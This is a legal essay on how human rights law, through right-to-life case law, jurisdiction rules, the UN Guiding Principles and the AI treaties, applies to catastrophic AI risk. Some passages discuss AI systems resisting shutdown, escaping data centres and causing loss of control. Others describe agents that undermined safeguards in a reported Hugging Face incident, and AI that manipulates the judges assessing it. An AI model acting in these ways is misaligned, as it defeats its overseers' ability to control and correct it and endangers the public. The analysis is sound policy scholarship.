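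The case for emergency plans is strong for infrastructure. Budayeva requires warning systems for foreseeable disasters, and the Human Rights Committee mentions cyberattacks on essential services. If a city lost its water supply because nobody could run the pumps without AI, the authorities would struggle to defend themselves. It is less clear how a state could plan for a system that resisted being switched off. The plan would have to focus on detecting the problem and cutting off the system's computing power before it spread, because relief after the event, which makes up most of an ordinary disaster plan, would be useless against extinction.

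The duty to inform people has the longest record. In Guerra v Italy (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because people living near a fertiliser factory had waited years for essential information about the risk of an accident. Vilnes v Norway (2013) may be even more relevant to AI. Companies that employed deep-sea divers in the North Sea kept their decompression tables confidential for competitive reasons. These tables determined how quickly a diver could surface. The Court found that Norway had violated the divers' right to private life by failing to ensure they had the information they needed to judge the risk. AI companies would have a similar reason to keep test results secret. But people need to know how dangerous a model is, and telling them does not require publishing instructions for producing a pathogen it can help design.

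Investigation is the best established of the seven once people have died. The Strasbourg court imposed a duty to investigate partly because the authorities are often the only ones who know enough to explain a complex accident. With frontier AI the company usually knows most, so investigators would need the power to obtain its records and examine the model. Öneryıldız would not by itself oblige a state to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which killed nobody. In his September letter, Türk asked for an independent body to investigate serious AI incidents immediately, which is more than the case law clearly requires. The request is still sensible, because an investigation that begins only after a catastrophe may be too late to help anyone.

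### Whether the duty could require a pause

None of these judgments ordered a government to stop an industry. In Öneryıldız the Court criticised the city council for opposing a temporary closure of the tip, but the remedy it had in mind was installing pipes to extract the gas. In Cannavacciuolo, the case about toxic waste near Naples, the Court gave Italy two years to produce a clean-up strategy, an independent monitoring body and a public information platform. Judges normally decide whether a government did too little and let it choose what to do next.

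A short pause to complete an assessment would be the easiest to justify. Under Greenpeace Nordic, the authorities must have the assessment before they authorise a dangerous activity, so a developer that had not finished its tests would have to wait. A pause should also apply if a licensed model did something its tests had not predicted, because the original assessment would no longer be adequate. These pauses would affect particular models and end when the developer or the regulator had the missing evidence.

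A claimant who wanted a longer halt could use another passage from Öneryıldız. The Court held that authorities who know of a real and immediate risk must take the measures "necessary and sufficient" to protect people. If researchers had no way of making a certain kind of model safe, stopping its development might be the only sufficient measure. The logic is sound, but the claimant would first have to prove a real and immediate risk, and she probably could not prove one of extinction on the present evidence. She would also have to explain why a halt would not be a disproportionate burden, especially if companies in other countries continued.

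In a more radical part of the Inter-American climate opinion, the judges found by four votes to three that a peremptory rule bans causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment. No state may depart from a peremptory rule, such as the ban on torture, even by treaty. The judges reasoned that every other right depends on a habitable planet, so it would make no sense for international law to protect those rights while permitting the destruction of what they depend on.

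This would apply equally to human extinction through AI, because nobody can have rights once everyone is dead. But the judges were considering conduct that scientists already knew to be damaging the climate, and they prohibited the damage itself. To extend this to a ban on AI research, a court would have to prohibit conduct whose probability of causing irreversible harm is unknown, and decide how large that probability must be. The opinion gives no guidance on that.

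A claimant would have a better chance in a country whose law already required official approval for AI development. In Taşkın v Turkey (2004), Turkish courts had annulled a gold mine's permit because of the danger from its use of cyanide, but the government let the mine operate anyway. The Strasbourg court found a violation of the neighbours' right to private life. It did not have to decide whether the mine was too dangerous, because the Turkish courts had already done so. If a national court cancelled an AI developer's licence on safety grounds, a government that let the developer continue training would be in much the same position.

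## Whether people abroad and future generations are protected

Most frontier AI comes from a few companies in the United States and China, but an accident with it could kill people anywhere. Suppose AI agents running in an American data centre disabled a hospital in Nairobi and patients died. Kenya owes those patients protection, but its inspectors cannot enter the data centre. The United States could have supervised the company, but it would deny owing the patients anything under human rights law. Whether it did owe them anything depends on jurisdiction, which human rights treaties use to mean the link between a state and a person that makes the state answerable for that person's rights.

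### The Strasbourg court's refusal

Six young people from Portugal tried to hold 33 European states responsible for heatwaves and wildfires. They relied on rights including the right to life and the right to private life, according to Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024). They later dropped the complaint against Ukraine because of the war. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) that only Portugal, where the applicants lived, had jurisdiction over them. It also rejected the complaint against Portugal, because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

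The Court normally accepts that a state has jurisdiction abroad when it controls foreign territory, as in a military occupation, or when its agents control a person, such as a prisoner. The applicants proposed adding control over their "Convention interests", meaning the things their rights protect, but the Court insisted on control over the person. It accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that these emissions harm people elsewhere, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind". It did not think this justified a new kind of jurisdiction. The scale of an AI catastrophe would therefore not be enough to bring a claimant within a foreign state's jurisdiction.

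Some of the Court's other reasons are weaker for AI. The judges stressed that greenhouse gases come from basic activities such as transport, housing and farming, and that nobody can generally trace them to particular installations. Frontier models, by contrast, come from a few well-known developers and very large data centres. The judges also confined their decision to climate change and left open how they would treat "more localised" environmental harm across a border. If unsafe AI caused a chemical plant to leak into a neighbouring country, people there might still have a case. But the judges were most concerned about states owing duties to "people practically anywhere in the world", and an AI system that escaped human control would have victims anywhere, even though its source would be identifiable.

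Several organisations had warned the Court that a narrow view of jurisdiction would leave people without protection. The judges replied that it would not, because each state answers for its own share of the problem. That reasoning is less convincing for AI. France could keep an unsafe American model off the French market, and people living in France could complain if it failed to, but France could not stop AI agents from escaping from a data centre in Texas. A post on Verfassungsblog calls it an "odd result" that a state can control the source of a harm and still have no jurisdiction over the victims.

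The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to protect people abroad when the state itself kills them. In Carter v Russia (2021), it held Russia responsible for the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, whom Russian agents had poisoned in London. In July 2025, it held that people hit by Russian military attacks in Ukraine were within Russia's jurisdiction, even where Russia did not control the territory. A European state might therefore be held responsible for deaths abroad if its army let AI choose the targets.

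There is also a limited exception for investigations. A state that opens its own criminal inquiry into a death abroad may have to conduct it properly. If British prosecutors investigated deaths in Nairobi caused by a London company's model, the victims' relatives could perhaps complain about a poor investigation, but not about Britain's failure to prevent the deaths.

### Control over the source of the harm

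The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already accepted the idea that the European Court of Human Rights refused. In its request for the Inter-American Court's 2017 advisory opinion, OC-23/17, Colombia suggested that a treaty on pollution in the Caribbean had created a shared area of jurisdiction at sea. The court rejected this because a person's presence in a particular area is not enough to establish jurisdiction. But it held that when pollution crosses a border and violates someone's rights, that person is under the jurisdiction of the state it came from, provided there is a causal link between what happened in that state and the violation. The judges reasoned that this state controls the activity and can prevent the harm. According to the American Society of International Law's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, no human rights tribunal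 had considered cross-border environmental harm before.

The drafting history of the American Convention supported extending jurisdiction beyond a state's territory. A 1968 draft protected people "in their territory and subject to their jurisdiction", and the negotiators removed the reference to territory the following year. The judges still called jurisdiction abroad exceptional and said that not every negative effect makes a state responsible.

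The patients in Nairobi would fit this test well if a court applied it outside environmental law. The company ran the agents in the United States, and the American government could have regulated the company. The causal link would be harder to prove if a terrorist in a third country had used an American model to design a pathogen, because his decisions would come between the company's conduct and the deaths.

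In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the independent experts who monitor the Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted the Inter-American test in Sacchi v Argentina. *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina* (Tigre and Lichet, 2021) describes how 16 young people complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee held that children abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if the state controls the sources of the emissions and its acts or omissions are causally linked to the harm. It also found that the state could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

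The Committee nevertheless refused to examine the children's complaint further because they had not first used the courts of the states they accused, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sacchi, et al. v. Argentina, et al*. The children had argued that this would be pointless. Argentine law allows a defendant to object to a claimant who neither lives nor owns property there, which they said would exclude 15 of the 16. They would also have needed separate proceedings in five countries. Argentina answered that its law gives many people and organisations standing in environmental cases, and that the court fee was under 50 US cents. A foreign claimant in an AI case would probably also have to use domestic courts first, and American litigation costs a good deal more.

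Sacchi could matter more for AI than its outcome suggests, because China is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 6 of the convention protects every child's right to life, and China's reservation to that article concerns family planning. Under the Committee's reasoning, China would owe a duty to a child in Nairobi endangered by a Chinese company's AI. The United States, however, is the only UN member state that has not ratified the convention.

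### The Human Rights Committee and the United States

The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of the right to life. Under paragraph 63 of its general comment 36, a state has jurisdiction over everyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". This includes people abroad if the state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Paragraph 22 is even more useful to a claimant in an AI case because it covers companies. States must take measures to ensure that corporate activities on their territory are consistent with the right to life of people elsewhere, if the effect is direct and reasonably foreseeable.

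The Committee applied this reasoning in a 2020 decision about a boat carrying migrants from Libya. The boat sank in October 2013 in the part of the Mediterranean where Malta was responsible for rescues, and more than 200 people died. The Committee found that Italy had jurisdiction over the passengers. They had telephoned the Italian rescue centre, an Italian naval ship was nearby, and the law of the sea obliged Italy to help. These facts created what the Committee called a special relationship of dependency. Most victims of an AI accident would have had no such contact with the American government beforehand, so the case only partly supports their claim.

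The United States holds that its obligations under the ICCPR do not extend to people abroad. Article 2 requires each state to protect individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government reads this to mean that a person must meet both conditions. It repeated this view in its 2017 comments on the draft of general comment 36. The drafting history gives this reading some support. Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, wanted the word "territory" included so that her country would not have to guarantee the covenant's rights in occupied Germany and Japan.

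Taken literally, though, the American reading would let a government kidnap its critics abroad without violating the covenant. The Committee rejected this reading in 1981 in the case of Lilian Celiberti, whom Uruguayan agents had seized in Brazil. The International Court of Justice also held in 2004 that the covenant can apply to what a state does outside its territory. Both decisions strongly support applying the covenant when the state itself acts abroad. They give weaker support to a duty to regulate a company at home for the benefit of foreigners, because that duty depends mainly on the Committee's own interpretation.

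| | When a person abroad is within a state's jurisdiction | The patients in Nairobi | Are the United States and China parties to the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | The state controls the territory or the person | Almost certainly outside | Neither |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | The state controls the activity, which causes the harm | Probably within, if the test applies beyond the environment | Neither |
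| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | As above, and the harm is reasonably foreseeable | Children probably within, on the same condition | China only |
| UN Human Rights Committee | The state's activities affect the right to life directly and foreseeably | Probably within | United States only |

### Duties owed to other states

Kenya could avoid the dispute about jurisdiction over individuals by complaining in its own name. Under customary law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. The rule goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. The tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State. In Corfu Channel (1949), Albania had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and more than forty sailors died.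 The International Court of Justice held more broadly that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out states' duties to prevent cross-border harm in its 2001 articles. Under these articles, a state must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, have their risks assessed, and notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. The articles cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment. Their definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is how many people describe the danger from AI.

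But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". They would cover a pathogen escaping from an automated laboratory, but it is less clear that they would cover a software attack on a hospital's computers, even if patients died. States also disagree about whether the customary duty extends to computer networks. In 2021 the British government said there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule for cyberspace, although other governments, including France's, think a duty of due diligence applies there.

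Customary law also obliges states to cooperate in preventing environmental harm, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion. By analogy, states might have to warn other governments quickly about an escaped AI system and consult them before an especially dangerous experiment. But victims would depend on their own government to act on their behalf, and it might prefer not to quarrel with the United States or China.

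### People not yet born

An AI catastrophe could also harm people born long after it. In February 2023 a group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will, and argue that human rights treaties contain no time limit that excludes them. Under the principles, states should therefore take precautions for future people, avoid discriminating against them and arrange for someone to represent their interests. The experts present this largely as an interpretation of existing law. But no government adopted the principles, and courts have usually been more cautious about giving rights to people who do not yet exist.

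In its Neubauer order of 2021, the German Federal Constitutional Court found Germany's climate law partly unconstitutional because the law allowed generous emissions until 2030 and did not adequately regulate reductions after that. Young people might then have had to accept drastic restrictions on almost everything they did. The court protected the future freedom of people who were already alive. It held that the state also has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present. Some of the complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court did not decide whether Germany owed them a duty of protection, but found that Germany had not violated any such duty.

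The argument about freedom in the German climate case could also apply to a gradual loss of political control. If a government handed so many functions to AI that nobody could take them back, it would limit what today's teenagers could decide by voting in 2050. They could bring a complaint on their own behalf, without having to represent people not yet born. But a court would have no equivalent of the carbon budget, the limit on remaining emissions that the German judges used to assess the climate law.

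The Inter-American Court has gone further by treating a healthy environment as both an individual and a collective right. ESCR-Net's *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*, from a network of human rights organisations, notes that this right includes future generations. The court's 2025 climate opinion, AO-32/25, used the same approach to recognise a right to a healthy climate. A collective right avoids the need to identify a particular future victim, but this one covers only environmental damage.

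The philosopher Derek Parfit described a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government must choose between strict and lax rules on AI. The choice will affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so the two policies would have produced entirely different people. If the lax rules led to an AI-enforced tyranny, someone born under it in 2150 could not say that those rules had made her worse off, because she would never have existed under the strict ones. If her life is still worth living, it is hard to say how the government harmed her.

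This is a serious problem for theories on which harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. It is less serious for human rights, which set a minimum that everyone should have. Some of the children in the Terra dei Fuochi might never have been born if Italy had cleaned up the waste, because their parents might not have met. No court would ask the children to disprove this before holding that they had a right to clean water. Similarly, the woman in 2150 could complain of the tyranny without comparing her life under it with some other life.

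### People who would never exist

This answer does not work for extinction, because the people it prevented from existing would have no lives to which a minimum standard could apply. Never conceiving a person does not deprive her of life, or else couples who used contraception would be violating someone's rights. In Vo v France (2004), the European Court of Human Rights would not even decide whether the right to life protects a foetus, and it left the question of when life begins largely to states. The Maastricht Principles do not clearly protect these people either, since they cover generations that will exist.

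UNESCO's member states addressed the issue more directly in a 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, declaring that present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". The wording avoids the philosophical difficulty by giving no rights to possible people, but the declaration is not binding.

For most AI dangers, a claimant does not need to settle whether future generations have rights. A catastrophe that caused human extinction this century would kill billions of people who are alive today, and their right to life is not in doubt. Even a forecast that extends to 2100 concerns people now living, since a child born in 2026 would be 74 that year. The law professor Stephen Humphreys argues in *Against Future Generations* (2022) that talk of future generations in climate debates draws attention away from duties to people alive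 now. His argument has some force for AI too. A claimant who relied on trillions of possible descendants would add a controversial premise to a case that is already weakest on its evidence.

Future people would matter more if a danger developed so slowly that nobody now alive would suffer from it, or if extinction came about without killing anyone, for example because people stopped having children. They would also matter if a court had to decide how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce a very small risk. Present law gives courts little guidance on that question.

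### Whether one state's restraint would change anything

A government accused of doing too little about AI could answer that other countries would go ahead anyway. Druzin and colleagues write that the release of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, intensified competition with American companies. Australia made a similar argument about greenhouse gases in Billy, and courts in climate cases have mostly rejected it.

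In Urgenda (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government argued that the country's share of world emissions was very small. The court replied that each state must do its part, because otherwise every state could escape responsibility by pointing to the others. It also reasoned that no reduction is negligible, since each one leaves more of the carbon budget unused.

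The European Court of Human Rights held in KlimaSeniorinnen (2024) that each state has its own share of responsibility, whatever other states do. The applicants only had to show that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had acted. The Court took this test from cases about authorities who had failed to protect children from abuse.

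This reasoning suits climate change because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the warming, so every cut prevents a little of it. Loss of control over AI might be very different, because a single developer could cause the whole disaster. The state that hosted this developer could not then argue in its defence that others had contributed to the harm. Its position would be more like Turkey's before the explosion at the Istanbul rubbish tip, when the authorities could have prevented the deaths without help from abroad.

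Nobody knows beforehand which developer would cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies in different countries each had an independent 1% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them would do so is about 4.9%. If one government eliminated the risk from its company, the total would fall to about 3.9%. That is a reduction of about a fifth, which is as much as one could expect from one state in five. It should count as a real prospect of mitigating the harm, at least if a court accepted that reducing a probability is enough.

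The calculation assumes that the other four companies would behave exactly as before. A government could argue that if it held back its own careful developer, a more reckless one abroad would take the lead and the total risk would rise. The Dutch government made a similar argument, that cutting emissions at home would increase them elsewhere, and lost partly because it had not shown this would happen. A court should require similar evidence about AI, but the argument is stronger for AI because being first could bring a decisive military or commercial advantage.

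This argument, like the one about lost investment, is stronger against a long halt than against containment or accident reporting. Better security could even stop a foreign competitor from stealing a developer's models. If a government believed that only joint action could reduce the danger, it would also have to explain what it had done to seek an agreement.

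## What companies that build AI owe

The duties discussed so far fall on states, but companies decide when to train a frontier model, how to test it and when to release it. Human rights treaties do not bind these companies directly, because only states can ratify the treaties or be defendants before the bodies that monitor them. The UN Human Rights Committee confirmed in a 2004 general comment that the ICCPR has no "direct horizontal effect" in international law, meaning that one private party cannot rely on it against another. If a company's AI agents disabled a hospital and a patient died, her family could sue the company under national law, but they could complain to the Committee only about a state's failure to regulate the company.

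In 2003 a group of UN experts approved draft norms that would have given companies many of the same duties as states. Business groups and several governments objected, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, then spent six years on a less ambitious text for the UN. The Human Rights Council endorsed it unanimously in June 2011 as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

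### The UN Guiding Principles

The 31 principles rest on three ideas: states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims need a remedy. The companies' part is a responsibility rather than a legal duty. A later United Nations resolution still calls states the "primary duty-bearers" and only encourages technology companies to implement the principles. But the responsibility does not depend on which treaties a company's government has ratified, so a Chinese developer should respect the right to life as much as a British one.

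A company should publicly commit to respecting human rights, carry out human rights due diligence, and help to repair any harm it causes or contributes to. Due diligence means identifying, preventing and mitigating harm, and accounting for how the company has dealt with it. A developer that finds its new model can break into hospital computers, for example, could prevent the harm by removing that ability, or mitigate it by giving access only to vetted security firms. It should then check whether the restriction works and report what it has done. Companies may balance this openness against legitimate confidentiality, as the Council of Europe explains.

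How much a company should do also depends on its involvement. A developer that lost control of its own agents would have caused any harm they did, and should stop or prevent it. If criminals used its model to attack a hospital, and the developer had ignored known weaknesses in its safeguards, it might have contributed to the harm. If the safeguards were reasonable, the harm might only be linked to its product. The developer should then use whatever influence it has to prevent further harm, for example by closing the criminals' account, but need not provide a remedy itself. BSR, a non-profit consultancy on responsible business, notes that OpenAI supplies, develops and deploys AI, so it could be involved in any of these ways.

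### Ranking harms by severity

If a company cannot deal with every harm at once, Principle 24 gives priority to the most severe harms and to those that delay would make irremediable. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how far it is impossible to restore them to their earlier position). A developer might rank the possible harms from a frontier model like this:

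| Harm | Scale | Scope | Could the victims be restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control | Death | Everyone | No |
| An attack with an AI-designed pathogen | Death and serious illness | Thousands to billions | Not those who died |
| Computer failure at a city's hospitals | Delayed treatment, some deaths | Thousands | Partly |
| Wrongly refused welfare benefits | Hardship | Possibly millions | Mostly, if officials correct the error quickly |

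The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles makes severity the dominant factor in deciding which risks to address first, and probability is not one of the three criteria for severity. Risk managers, by contrast, usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose a model is certain to interrupt 100,000 people's benefits for a week and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is only 0.1, so a risk manager might reasonably fix the benefits first. Under the Guiding Principles, the accident comes first because deaths are irreversible, whereas officials can still pay the benefits late.

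This rule gives extinction risks high priority, perhaps too high. Taken literally, it would put any imaginable route to extinction ahead of harm that is already happening. The problem is less serious than it looks, because the ranking decides only what a company does first, and the company remains responsible for the other harms. But the principles set no minimum probability, and they need one. The seabed chamber's standard, plausible indications of risk, would be a sensible choice.

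The ranking also does not show how much risk is acceptable. A company could rank extinction first, spend heavily on preventing it, and still train a model that carried a substantial risk of causing it.

Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that must prioritize should first address the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. The criterion of delay may be more useful in practice. A company cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so it should test for dangerous abilities before publication, even if it has not yet dealt with a graver danger elsewhere.

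### What UN bodies have told developers

Foundation models are general AI models on which other companies build products. *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), from the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, says thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models would be an important basis for managing risk along the whole value chain. This is sensible, since a hospital that buys an AI product can rarely find out how the developer trained the underlying model.

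The office addressed AI developers again in a 2025 report. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, the office recommended that developers carry out due diligence throughout an AI system's life, set up effective complaints procedures, consult the groups concerned and report openly on risks. It also asked investors to favour companies that respect human rights. The Centre's summary covers familiar concerns such as discrimination, privacy and the exploitation of workers who prepare training data. The recommended procedures could also cover catastrophic risks, but developers would have to work out for themselves what that required.

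*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (A/HRC/59/53), a 2025 report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, is about states and businesses that buy or use AI without developing it. It mostly concerns "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific tasks, and does not directly cover development. However, the Working Group adds that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

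Buyers still matter for catastrophic risk, because a water company that lets AI agents run its pumps creates a danger the developer may know nothing about. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that many businesses had bought and deployed AI without adequate ways to identify, prevent or mitigate harm to people. It also found that complex supply chains make it unclear who is responsible. For example, Spain's football league disputed a fine over biometric checks in stadiums, arguing that it did not process the data. A water company and its AI supplier could similarly blame each other after an outage, though both may be responsible under the Guiding Principles.

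### OpenAI's safety policy and the Guiding Principles

AI companies have also written their own policies on catastrophic risk. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The table compares that version with the Guiding Principles.

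| Step in the Guiding Principles | OpenAI's policy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | A published policy on severe harm | A commitment to human rights as such |
| Identifying harm | Tests for the three kinds of ability | Consultation with people who might be harmed |
| Preventing and mitigating harm | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | An outside body that decides whether the safeguards are good enough |
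| Tracking results | Further assessment as evidence changes | Feedback from affected people |
| Accounting for harm | Published test results when OpenAI releases a frontier model | A duty to answer to anyone outside the company |
| Remedy | None | Complaints, compensation and repair |

OpenAI matches the Guiding Principles well on testing and safeguards, and in some respects is more specific, since the Principles contain no thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include whether the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, which is close to Principle 24. But OpenAI also requires that the risk be measurable, so it left abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help or undermine safeguards in a separate group for further research. Under the Guiding Principles, being hard to measure would not be a reason to give a danger lower priority.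 The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents undermined safeguards, suggests that this difference matters.

Companies can sometimes consult affected people even when a danger threatens everyone. For attacks on infrastructure, for example, OpenAI could ask hospitals and water companies how long they could manage without their computers. Where consultation is impossible, the Guiding Principles suggest alternatives such as independent experts and civil society groups.

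Companies have less excuse for failing to provide a remedy. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* explains that mitigation reduces the extent or likelihood of a harm, and that the company must then remedy whatever harm remains. On this view, a developer whose agents damaged a hospital's computers should help restore them and compensate the patients.

At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, senior managers decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may bring in outside testers, but it largely chooses when. The Guiding Principles would do little to correct this, since no tribunal enforces them and a company that ignores them faces mainly bad publicity.

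OpenAI also says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Guiding Principles contain no exception for companies whose competitors behave worse. OpenAI's reasoning is partly persuasive for misuse, since withholding an ability protects few people if criminals can get it elsewhere. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second unsafe system adds a danger of its own.

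### How voluntary standards become law

In 2024 the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive made a version of human rights due diligence compulsory for large companies. Early in 2026, before companies had to comply, the EU narrowed its scope. The amended rules will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide sales, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in sales within the EU. Google and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, and a younger AI company would have to comply once its EU sales passed €1.5 billion.

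The directive protects the right to life, and national authorities will be able to fine companies that neglect their due diligence. But it generally does not cover what customers do with a company's products, which is a serious gap for AI. It covers the company's own operations, its suppliers and some distribution of its products, so an accident during training could come under the directive, but a terrorist's use of the finished model probably would not. The directive also lets companies rank harms by likelihood as well as severity, which weakens the priority that the Guiding Principles give to unlikely catastrophes. The 2026 amendments removed the common EU rules on suing companies for damages, so victims will depend more on national law.

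A proposed UN treaty would apply more widely. The Human Rights Council voted in 2014 to begin negotiations, with China in favour and the United States and the EU's members on the Council against, but governments have yet to adopt a text. The drafts would oblige states to require due diligence from companies and make them liable for harm. They would not impose duties on companies directly, so even a finished treaty would do little about a developer whose home state refused to join.

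National courts can act without new legislation. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn. The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie had brought the case under a general provision of the civil code that requires people and companies to take reasonable care. The judges used human rights and the Guiding Principles to decide what that care involved.

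The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. It accepted that the right to protection from dangerous climate change could influence what private companies owe each other and the public, even though human rights treaties bind only states. It rejected the 45% figure because climate science did not provide an agreed percentage for an individual company. Shell already planned sufficient cuts to emissions from its own operations by 2030. The court also thought that an order covering customers' emissions might achieve nothing, since other companies could sell the fuel instead. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

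This reasoning would help a claimant show that an AI developer owed a duty of care under Dutch law, but she might then struggle to obtain an order, as Milieudefensie did. Scientists have not agreed on how safe a frontier model must be, just as they have not agreed on how much Shell must cut its emissions. She would have a better chance if she asked for a specific precaution that experts widely support, such as properly isolating agents during dangerous tests. The developer's own safety policy could be evidence that the precaution was feasible. But the policy could also help the developer, as Shell's plans helped Shell, if a court believed that the company would follow it without an order.

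### Requiring AI systems to respect rights

A more radical idea is to build human rights into the AI itself. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes requiring AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights not to be killed or tortured. The proposal leaves out positive rights, such as a right to health care, because not every AI system should have to fulfill them. It also does not cover military AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky chose negative rights because governments broadly agree on them, and because even authoritarian governments would not want machines violating rights on their own initiative.

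Their definition avoids philosophical disputes about what rights mean. An AI system's behaviour respects human rights if a designated system of courts or expert bodies would judge that it does. Before acting, the AI would predict that judgment, using past cases, legislation and human feedback. It would reject plans with too high a risk of violating someone's rights, and a penalty proportional to the risk would discourage it from choosing the others. An international convention would list the protected rights. National courts would do most of the enforcement, against manufacturers and operators, so AI systems would not need legal personality.

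The penalty for violating a right must be large enough, because an AI might otherwise accept it to reach a sufficiently attractive goal. Suppose a task can earn the system at most 100 points, and its designers will tolerate no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation. The penalty should then be 100 divided by 0.001, or 100,000 points. A plan with a 1% chance of a violation would carry an expected penalty of 1,000 points, more than the task could earn. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the formula as the maximum reward divided by *p*, but describe *p* as the probability with which the system should respect the right. This seems to be a slip, because setting *p* to 99.9% would make the penalty only about 100 points. The formula works if *p* is instead the highest tolerable chance of a violation. Even then, it fails if the task's reward has no limit, a problem they leave open.

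When researchers tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, it was uncertain whether an AI could recognise a human rights violation at all. They gave it a plan to show people conspiracy videos to make their clicks easier to predict. GPT-3 identified a violation of freedom of thought, but the researchers did not consider such answers reliable. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the greater difficulty now is making sure that a system acts on what it recognises.

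A capable system might manipulate the people who judge it, since the definition depends on their verdict. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard this as one of the main unsolved problems. They suggest giving the judges AI tools and letting later judges revise a verdict when they discover a deception. They also suggest choosing some plans at random not to carry out and showing later judges the AI's predictions of the results, since those plans could not have influenced them. These measures might help, but they assume that the designers can make the AI care about a penalty that may come years later. People would most need protection from an AI that pursued other aims, and such an AI would have no reason to respect the verdict.

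The proposal also has the usual weaknesses of international law. Governments might dilute the list of rights during negotiations, or ignore the convention afterwards. Judges might take on decisions that belong to legislatures. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that their proposal offers only limited protection against harm that builds up across society in ways neither the AI nor the judges can predict. A gradual loss of political control could happen this way, through the combined effect of thousands of systems that each respected everyone's negative rights.

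## How AI treaties and statutes put the duty into practice

No government has adopted the convention that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose, but the Council of Europe has produced a treaty on AI and human rights, and the EU has a detailed AI statute. A European government accused of neglecting catastrophic risk would probably point to these rules in its defence. A court would then compare them with measures such as licensing, testing and accident investigation, which human rights judges have required for other dangerous activities.

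### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Article 4 requires each party to ensure that AI systems are developed and used consistently with its existing human rights obligations. The treaty creates no new human rights. It therefore reinforces any duty that the right to life may already impose to protect people from AI catastrophe, but does not create that duty.

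The Council of Europe's handbook on human rights and AI also relies on existing law. It explains the state's duty to protect people from businesses mainly through the decisions of the Strasbourg court and of the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a separate treaty on social rights. For the right to life, the relevant decisions are in cases such as Öneryıldız, none of which was about AI. The handbook also cites a 2016 recommendation by the Council's governments that states encourage companies to carry out human rights due diligence and, where appropriate, require it. The recommendation is not binding, but it makes it harder for those governments to argue that the conduct of AI companies is not their concern.

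The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. If an army's AI system escaped and killed people, the victims' relatives would have to rely on the right to life alone.

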